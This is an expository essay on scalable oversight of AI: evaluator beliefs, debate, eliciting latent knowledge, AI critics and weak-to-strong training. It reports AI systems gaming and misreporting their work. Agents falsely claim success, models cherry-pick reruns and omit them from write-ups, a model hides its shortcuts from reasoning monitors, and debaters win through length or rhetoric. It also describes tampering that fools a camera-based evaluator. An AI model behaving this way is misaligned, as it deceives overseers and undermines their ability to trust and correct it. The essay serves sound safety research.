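If the evaluator's beliefs cause the error, a training algorithm with information about those beliefs could allow for them. In the 2017 experiments, evaluators approved of a robot hand that only seemed to hold an object, and ordinary RLHF treated their approval as a preference for that hand position. An algorithm with the information that they believed the hand was holding the object could infer a preference for successful grasps.

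Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this idea. They assume that people judge behaviour by its features, and that each feature has a fixed worth:

true value = sum over features of (amount really present × worth)

rating = sum over features of (amount the evaluator believes is present × worth)

If the algorithm has the evaluator's beliefs and ratings, it can solve for the worths, which are the only unknowns. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. From her ratings of −3, 1, 0 and 4, the algorithm can work out that she gives these features worths of −2, 2, 1 and −1.

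The method can recover the true objective even if the evaluator makes mistakes. Suppose an evaluator rates one valid program at 5 and a second, identical except for a security hole that the evaluator notices, at −15. A security hole must therefore be worth −20. If the first program also had a hole that the evaluator missed, the algorithm can correct its score from 5 to −15.

Now suppose the evaluator never notices a hole in any program. The worth of a hole is then multiplied by 0 in every equation, so it can't be inferred from the ratings. A worth of −20 fits them perfectly, and so does a worth of +1, which would reward an agent for adding holes. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't help, but rating one program with an obvious hole would be enough to determine the worth.

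Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour. This is the case, for example, when the features of every behaviour can be built by adding and scaling the features that the evaluator believes the rated examples have. Other knowledge can make up for missing examples. If children are known to like scariness exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three stories can be enough to work out Alice's tastes.

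Ambiguity remains in the CUDA example, where a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent tried to discard errors. An algorithm can learn only the average value of these two kinds of success from the ratings, so it could wrongly give a high value to success with errors discarded and still match every rating. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three tests. They attribute its one failure to this ambiguity and one of its successes to luck.

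The method is hard to use because nobody has a list of what evaluators believe. An approximate list may be enough, since Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result. Lang and Forré suggest getting both the features and the beliefs from a large AI model, whose internal representations may already contain the concepts people use. They leave testing this to future work.

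The algorithm also needs accurate information about what really happened. It can correct the score of the program with the missed security hole only if something detects the hole, and a developer with a reliable detector could simply tell the evaluator about it. Modelling beliefs helps most when an AI has detected more than people have but hasn't learned how much they would care about what it found.

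### When the agent writes its own report

In the CUDA example, the log is generated automatically, and the agent can only leave things out of it. Lang and colleagues set aside cases where the AI itself tells people how things went, such as an agent that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. Agents now routinely end a task with such a report, and often record their reasoning as they work.

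In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how judges deal with these accounts. They collected 1,019 recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people independently reviewed every screenshot, thought and action in each recording, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. Twenty-seven AI models then judged whether each agent had succeeded, using its last five screenshots and the text of its reasoning and actions.

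The best judge gave the right verdict 89.7% of the time. On 284 hard cases, many of which the human annotators had disagreed on, its score fell to 69.7%, no better than answering "failed" every time. Two thirds of all the judges' errors were unfinished tasks accepted as complete. Many of the failed runs in the hard set ended with the agent claiming success.

To find out what the judges relied on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the evidence at a time.

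| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | 5–7% |
| None, but the judge ran again with some randomness | 6–9% |
| No stated reasoning | 11.6% |
| No stated reasoning or description of actions | 22.7% |

They conclude that the judges follow the agent's text much more than the screen. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because the last test removed all the text but no test removed all the screenshots. Relying on the text was also often sensible, since it includes what the agent typed, which later screenshots may not show. The judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points without the text, and by 1.8 points when only the reasoning was removed. The agent's account is therefore useful on average, but it is least reliable when a failed run looks like a successful one, which is when a correct verdict matters most for training.

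These results concern AI judges. People with enough time did better, but Sun and colleagues report that the hard cases briefly fooled trained annotators too. Labelling and checking took roughly 800 hours, or about 47 minutes per recording, whereas an evaluator usually gets a few seconds or minutes.

An agent's report can also mislead through true statements, as the shopping chatbots' paltering did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. They had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's method didn't improve performance.

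Both models made their results look better by rerunning almost identical experiments and benefiting from chance. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable wrote in its working notes that it was rerunning an experiment "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its final write-up, Fable mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measurements, while Sol left them out of its own.

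The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. According to Owen and Bye, they "weren't directly untrue". The researchers found the problem by reading transcripts of the models' work, and eventually had to check every result.

Reading an AI's reasoning is a promising way to catch such behaviour, but training can make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to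 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

Suppose the signs in the solutions reflect the number of shortcuts. Then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a fall from 89 to 80 and concluded that its behaviour had improved.

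In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't reach the reasoning, the model went on mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. It is still a realistic example of deceptive inflation, because the model could earn more reward by changing what it disclosed than by changing what it did.

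### Asking people to value an oil spill

Economists have faced a similar problem for decades. In March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Most Americans would never visit the coast it polluted, but many cared about it, and no market puts a price on that concern. Economists estimate such values by contingent valuation, in which they describe an outcome to people and ask what they would pay for it.

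Richard Carson and colleagues carried out a survey for the State of Alaska, later published as *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003). Interviewers took maps and photographs to about 1,000 homes, where they described the damage and a plan for escort ships that would prevent another such spill over the next ten years. They then asked people whether they would vote for the plan if it cost their household a given sum in extra tax. The median household would pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion across some 91 million households.

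Critics doubted that such answers measured how much people valued the outcome. In an Exxon-funded study, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from landing in ponds of waste oil. Each group read a different figure for how many birds the nets would save each year.

| Birds saved | Average payment offered | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
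| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The descriptions included the number of birds saved, but it barely affected people's judgement. An agent trained on these answers would learn that saving another 198,000 birds is worth only $8 more per household, so it would choose a plan that saved 2,000 birds over one that saved 200,000 if the larger plan cost each household $10 more.

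Daniel Kahneman, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade suggest an explanation in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999). People picture a single exhausted bird soaked in oil, and their answer reflects how strongly they feel about that image, which is the same however many birds die. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argue in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?* (1994) that people are expressing support for a good cause instead of valuing a particular result.

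Michael Hanemann defended the method in *Valuing the Environment Through Contingent Valuation* (1994). Desvousges and colleagues had questioned people in shopping malls and told them that the deaths amounted to "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population. Someone who paid attention to the percentages had a reason to treat the three cases as similar. Carson's 1997 review of other surveys found that people usually offer to pay more for a larger benefit. Critics reply that offering a little more isn't enough if the benefit is a hundred times as large.

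The US government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to settle the dispute. In 1993 the panel concluded that contingent valuation could give courts a starting point for assessing damage if surveys met strict conditions. Interviewers should question people face to face, describe the proposal accurately, remind people of their budgets and of other things they could buy, and check that people had understood. Researchers should test in advance whether photographs influenced the answers. The panel also wanted evidence that answers responded adequately to the size of the damage.

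This supports judging described outcomes only under conditions that AI developers rarely meet. The Alaska researchers spent more than a year developing and testing a description of a single outcome, whereas a training run may need a new description for every outcome. But developers could easily adopt the last requirement by changing one important number in a description, such as how many people a decision affects, and checking whether the ratings change by a sensible amount.

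### The same facts in different words

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme.

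Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme, though saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die.

A Bradley-Terry reward model would score the certain programme 0.94 above the gamble if trained on the first group's data, and 1.27 below it if trained on the second group's. Both groups had accurate and complete information. If an agent could choose how to word its own plans, training would favour whichever wording won more approval.

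Some psychologists think the experiment exaggerates the problem. In *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), David Mandel points out that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions don't mean the same thing. When Mandel specified that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, the effect disappeared, so precise wording may prevent part of the problem. But *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated an experiment of this kind with more than 6,000 people and found a clear effect, about half as large as the original.

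Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by how a choice is worded. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read the chances of surviving each treatment and others the chances of dying. Radiation carried no risk of immediate death, and 18% of the first group chose it, compared with 44% of the second. The wording affected doctors as much as patients.

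### How developers could improve descriptions

An independent record would solve the problem in the CUDA example. If the operating system kept its own log, which the agent couldn't alter, evaluators would see every failed installation. Hiding errors would then score 3 instead of 4.5, and the agent would do better to log them. Epoch's transcripts served the same purpose. But a full record covers only what somebody thought to record, and it may run to thousands of lines, so somebody has to summarise it. It must also remain independent. Google's accident suggests that an agent's reasoning is a more trustworthy record when training doesn't reward or punish its contents. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

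A separate person or AI system could write the description from such a record. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that this writer should see what the agent did but perhaps not its claim to have succeeded. Withholding all the text would lose too much evidence. The writer's incentive also needs to differ from the agent's, because a writer who earns reward for approval will learn to flatter the agent's work. Using several AI writers may add little if they make the same mistakes. When Sun and colleagues let the three best judges vote, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point over the best single judge.

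Evaluators could also ask the agent about whatever matters to the rating, as Lang and colleagues suggest. In the CUDA example, a truthful answer to "Did you discard any error messages?" would settle the matter. But the answer is another description by the system being judged, and training that rewards approval can teach it to answer "no" even when that is false. Researchers call the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. It is safer to let evaluators check for themselves, for example by running a program that needs CUDA. They still have to think of what to check, and an evaluator who has never heard of a certain kind of security hole won't look for it.

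Spot checks don't depend on the evaluator becoming suspicious. A developer picks some outcomes at random and has people investigate them fully. Lang and colleagues mention mixing a few expensive ratings based on full information with many cheap ones based on partial information. The difficulty is that a small number of checks may not remove the incentive to hide failures. In the CUDA example, a hidden failure scores −2 if nobody checks and −5 if somebody does, while an open failure always scores −4. If c is the share of cases that people check, hiding a failure scores

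−2 × (1 − c) − 5 × c = −2 − 3c

on average. This is worse than −4 only if people check more than two thirds of the cases. An extra penalty of 97 points for every failure that a check finds hidden would reduce the necessary share to 2%.

The penalty has to depend on what the investigators find in the world. If it depends on what the agent admits, the agent can avoid it by admitting less, as the model in Google's training run did. If a training run produces a million outcomes, checking even 2% of them can also take years of work.

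An agent's work is easier to check when the right answer is known before it starts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* used "shadow evaluations", in which agents worked on questions that people had already studied, so their research could be compared with the original study. This comparison can show how far to trust an agent's reports on similar tasks, though developers will mostly want to use agents on questions that nobody has answered yet.

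Records and spot checks don't correct framing, because they would confirm both that 200 people lived and that 400 died. A developer can limit an agent's influence by requiring every description to follow the same template, with the number saved next to the number lost, but this may not give evaluators a settled view. In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky report that people who saw both versions of the disease problem within a few minutes still often gave conflicting answers. When the researchers pointed out the conflict, people were typically puzzled, and many still wanted the certain programme in one version and the gamble in the other. If evaluators remain conflicted in this way, the developer who writes the template partly decides what the agent will learn to value.

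## Can people judge outcomes they do not understand?

A complete, accurate and neutrally worded description doesn't help an evaluator who can't understand it. Sometimes the only obstacle is length. A programmer who could follow any line of a million-line program will never read all of it. Sometimes the evaluator lacks expertise. Most people can't tell from a chemist's notes whether a new solvent is safe, though another chemist could. The hardest outcomes to judge are those that nobody has the concepts to understand. In 1850 nobody knew about radioactivity, so a doctor could have read a full physical description of radium paint without learning that it was dangerous.

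When length is the problem, a developer can add evaluators or divide the work, which is how OpenAI's researchers handled book summaries. When the evaluator lacks expertise, the developer can hire an expert or have an AI explain. Neither of these helps when no human has the relevant knowledge. But people can often see immediately why an outcome would be bad without knowing how it would come about. The doctor of 1850, for example, would have understood a warning that people who work with the paint may die of it. If an AI system can work out how such an outcome would come about, an honest report from it might be all an evaluator needs.

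### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) discuss how to train an AI to give such a report. They imagine a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. An AI runs the machinery and chooses its actions as follows.

1. A network called the predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show.
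2. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a model learns to predict the ratings.
3. The AI searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video scores highest, and carries it out.

People can't follow the more complicated sequences of actions, so they judge them by the predicted video. A sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera and still produce a video that looks perfect. But the predictor could forecast that video only by taking the tampering into account, so information about the tampering must be somewhere inside the network. Extracting that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

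The obvious method is to add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases simple enough for them to know the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues point out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts the results of the predictor's calculations into human terms. A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions.

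| What happens | What a person can see | Person's answer: is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it off | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief holds a photograph of it up to the lens | A hand, then a photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief uses a fault in the camera that nobody knows about | A diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

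Only the first three rows are suitable for training. Both reporters answer them correctly, so they get the same score, and a million more labels of the same kind would not change that. Adding cases like the last row would make matters worse, because the person would label them wrongly. If people make a predictable mistake once in every 1,000 labels, a million labels contain 1,000 such mistakes. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes, so it scores higher than the direct translator, which is marked wrong each time for giving the correct answer.

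This doesn't show that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would emerge, and that people might reasonably expect the direct translator to be more natural. They look for a method that works even in the worst case, because one that happens to work on today's systems might stop working soon after AI surpasses people, leaving little time to find another.

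The paper also considers getting better labels from a trusted person, who would operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 faults that a person could think of. The operator uses fault 9, while the onlookers check for faults 12, 17 and 90 and find nothing wrong. A reporter that copies the onlookers gives a wrong answer, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks for all 100 faults, still gets every label right. This second reporter will fail when the AI uses a fault that depends on physics nobody has discovered.

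AI assistants could teach the operator new physics, which would lengthen the list of faults. Christiano and colleagues doubt that the list would ever be complete with a reasonable amount of resources. A network trained only to predict can pick up regularities that nobody has explained. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. If AI continues to predict more than it can explain, the vault's AI will always have some information that people lack, even with the assistants' help.

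The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes another proposal, which uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator must give the same answer to both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is actually happening. But a reporter could also earn the reward without being any more truthful, by varying its answers with some irrelevant detail outside the camera's view, such as which guard is on duty.

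A developer could avoid the problem by restricting the AI to plans that people can tell in advance are good. Christiano and colleagues worry that plans nobody understands will be more effective, and that somebody will use them anyway.

### Critiques written by AI

A more modest approach is to have a second AI look for flaws in the first one's work and point them out to the evaluator. This assumes that people can confirm a particular flaw more easily than they can find it. For example, an evaluator who would never have noticed that a program fails on an empty list can confirm the failure by running the program on one.

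*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) tested AI criticism on difficult material by having 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. In several comments, the scientists credited the AI with a valid point that the human reviewers had missed. One scientist found the AI reviews very good on technical matters but thought that the human reviews, though less thorough, made points that "can only come from years of experience". These scientists were experts, so they could tell a good criticism from a bad one. Their comments are good evidence that AI critics can help when material is long or when people who know the subject overlook something, but they don't show whether someone without that knowledge would benefit.

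*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies judges who know less than the critic. A stronger AI model solved programming problems or logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. In some cases the judge heard only from the solver, and in others a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why. The critic improved judgements in three of five pairings of models, by 14 to 16 points on a measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. In one of the pairings, a simpler prompt halved the gain. Most of the improvement came from judges no longer accepting wrong solutions. Adding rounds of rebuttal after a single critique produced no measurable further improvement.

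In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after receiving criticism, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether a critic is better than the judge at this task, and whether the judge will verify the criticism, before relying on the critic. Five pairings are too few for a general rule, but both checks would make sense for human evaluators too.

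A critic also has to keep up with the system it criticises. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. If the work becomes harder to criticise faster than critics improve, evaluators will hear of fewer flaws as the work gets more sophisticated, and may take that as a sign that the work is good.

### Debate before a human judge

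Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a person decides which is right. Training rewards the winner, which gives each system an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The method works if a lie is harder to defend than to refute.

A debate can also narrow a question until a person can answer it. Suppose an AI has written a large change to a company's software, and a second AI claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step and cites the manual of a program the function relies on. The second replies that the company runs an older version of that program, to which the manual doesn't apply. The judge now only has to check which version the company runs, and doesn't need to understand the rest of the code.

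The largest recent test with human judges is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 507 people about scientific and technological developments, choosing ten that few of them would know about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in one exchange with AI, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, a single copy argued for one statement, which was false half the time.

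| What people received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly made people's answers more accurate, while a single advocate didn't. But the people who read a debate started with accuracy below 50%. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to 50%, so less than half of the 16-point gain was above chance. Voting worked better, and discussion after the debate added nothing. The votes were calculated afterwards from individual answers, so a developer could get them without bringing people together.

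People who were more confident were more often correct. Carro and colleagues pooled the people who had read a debate, with or without a later discussion, and found that 61.3% had answered correctly. Among those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% had. Only 28% of the answers were that confident, so a developer could get better training data by keeping only those answers, but would have to discard most of the data.

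Confidence was a worse guide in *Confirmation bias*, an earlier study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025). They told people that an AI was right most of the time but not always, which is closer to what an evaluator of a capable system would believe. In one experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read GPT-4's arguments for both answers. This helped when GPT-4's own answer was wrong, but made no difference overall. In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching the internet, some with its guidance and some without. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

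The setting explains part of the difference. A judge who always believed the lone advocate in the study by Carro and colleagues would be right half the time, while one who always believed GPT-4 would be right 75% of the time, which is hard to beat. If a judge who is right 60% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the AI is twice as likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with an AI did better than people or the AI alone. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the AI's answers to the rest. The advantage of working together will shrink as AI systems come to know everything their evaluators do.

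Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They found that rhetorical tricks moved verdicts by about 9 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit.

AI judges may be less affected by some of these problems, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed claims about COVID-19. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people of various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance.

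### Training on the results of debates

In all of these studies, the debaters were finished models. Training on verdicts is a harder test, because the debaters then learn what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, with a weaker AI model as judge. The same model solved a mathematics problem as "Alice" and argued as "Bob" that Alice's solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The problems had known answers, which the researchers used to measure progress but not to train the debaters.

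| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

Debate recovered 45% of the difference between the weak judge and the perfect checker. Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened later in training. Accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob, but without him it fell while rewards kept rising, the same overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured with reward models. Developers usually can't see where that peak is, so this stability matters more than two extra percentage points.

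The result depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In early attempts without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues capped criticisms at 150 words or fewer, which stopped this but also kept Bob from explaining complicated errors. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them similarly. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with human judges, who would have different weaknesses and might need different limits.

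### What debate can guarantee in theory

Mathematicians have studied how much a judge must read if both debaters play perfectly. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called cross-examination, in which one debater writes out a whole calculation step by step. The other either accepts it or disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step.

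With about a billion steps, it takes 30 binary digits to say which one is wrong, since 2³⁰ is about a billion. The judge reads those 30 digits and three more, for the result of the step and the two values that went into it. In general, for a calculation of s steps, the judge needs to read at most

log₂(s) + 3

digits. Doubling the length of the calculation adds a single digit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge's reading grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. As an answer to the problem of length, this could hardly be better.

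Debate assumes that the honest debater can always find the wrong step in an opponent's argument. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument that an honest one would need exponentially long to refute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims so difficult that neither side can check them. The honest debater may be sure that one of the claims is false but unable to say which, so the judge sees a detailed argument with no identified flaw.

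*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with errors hidden where neither side can find them. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden an error, the estimator can give low probabilities to the doubtful claims, and the prover won't reliably be able to show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The estimator can therefore win without locating the error, and without much more computing power than the prover.

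The drawback is that some true arguments also lose. If a proof has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and errors are independent, then 99.99% certainty in each step makes the conclusion about 90% certain. With 99.9% certainty in each step, the conclusion is only about 37% certain, and hardly anyone could tell 99.99% confidence from 99.9%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues guarantee success for an honest prover only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims make little difference to the conclusion. The argument for a program backed by many overlapping tests might qualify, because one unreliable test wouldn't matter much. If every workable argument for a true claim is fragile, the protocol rejects the claim, which is the safer error but means the protocol can't be used for such questions.

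These theorems also assume that the person correctly answers the small question left at the end. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists what else debate needs, including a solution to obfuscated arguments, assurance that training explores enough strategies, and good human input. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic human error as a weak point. If people reliably misjudge some kind of small question, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards it. A person who lacks the relevant concept may be unable to answer even the smallest question that a debate produces.

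### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach accepts that people will give some wrong answers and tries to train an AI that does better than its labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the idea in 2023 by letting a weak model stand in for people. They fine-tuned a stronger model on the weak one's answers, mistakes included, and measured how much of the gap between the two it closed:

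performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (student's best score − supervisor's score)

The student's best score is its score when trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60% and the student's best score is 80%, a student that scores 70% under that supervisor has recovered half the gap. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it.

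According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), this assumes that the strong model has already learned most of what it needs for the task, so the labels only have to show it which of its abilities to use. A child who makes many mistakes when marking a professional translator's work may still make it clear that the task is to translate into French, and the translator can then ignore the child's mistakes.

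The translator could also learn to write French as the child would. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the student surpasses its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. In other theories, the student surpasses its supervisor when developers stop training before it has fully learned the mistakes, or limit how closely it can fit its labels. These conditions are easier to meet when the mistakes look random to the student. Human mistakes often follow a pattern, which a powerful model could learn. It would then behave like the human simulator in the vault.

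Anthropic has since used AI to look for better training methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small open models, with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. Copies of Claude then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% for about $18,000. If the supervisor scored 60% and the best score was 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would give 79.4%.

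These figures show how well a student can do when somebody can measure its success. The copies of Claude had access to a server that scored their attempts against the correct answers, so they could discard the ones that failed. People supervising an AI that surpasses them would have no such server. The methods also didn't carry over well. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results then "vanished in production".

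### Can people check AI's own safety research?

Leike hopes that AI will do safety research for people to check, which works only if people are able to check it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this approach could go badly wrong even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a series of AI systems, each helping to assess whether its successor is safe to use, and fear that an assessment could be convincing but wrong.

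Tasks can be divided into crisp ones, on which experts reliably agree about what counts as success, and fuzzy ones. Proving a theorem is crisp, while recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to judge. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how well a laboratory test of honesty predicts behaviour in the world. Physicists of the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether, and gave up the idea only when experiments and a new theory forced them to. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes in this way, because using a dangerous system to learn whether it is dangerous could cause irreversible harm.

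Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find than a human researcher's. An AI may make mistakes no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. It may also produce more work than reviewers can read carefully, or rely on concepts they don't have. Training on human approval makes this worse, because it removes the mistakes reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Experiments by Wen and colleagues showed a similar effect, with RLHF making wrong answers harder to detect.

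Reviewers could also go wrong by combining sound papers badly. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in 10 million. But suppose all ten rest on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and all would be wrong if that theory were false. If the theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. AI researchers that had the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate doesn't yet solve this problem, because it was designed for arguments whose parts fit together by logic, not for weighing evidence that overlaps in unknown ways.

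Developers have reported that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. This is evidence that AI systems sometimes produce misleading work when a task is impossible, but not that reviewers miss it, because people caught these errors. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that automated researchers reduced known failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, but warns that this success may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

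Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), one of the proposals that Bowkis and colleagues based their picture of automated research on. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of deciding whether to trust an AI's work. Output-focused evaluation examines the work itself, for example by reading the argument, rerunning the code or testing a prediction. Process-focused evaluation examines what produced the work, such as how developers trained the AI, how it performs on similar questions with known answers, and how it works internally. Patients who can't assess a diagnosis use something similar to process-focused evaluation when they choose a doctor with good training and a good record.

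Carlsmith expects much of alignment research to resemble biology or computer science, where experiments expose many errors and human reviewers have a decent record. Companies that want AI to do those sciences will have a commercial reason to solve the same evaluation problems. The hardest part is research closer to philosophy or to forecasting the distant future, where neither experiments nor formal proofs help much. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can build an AI that does alignment research as well as top experts without major advances in that kind of research.

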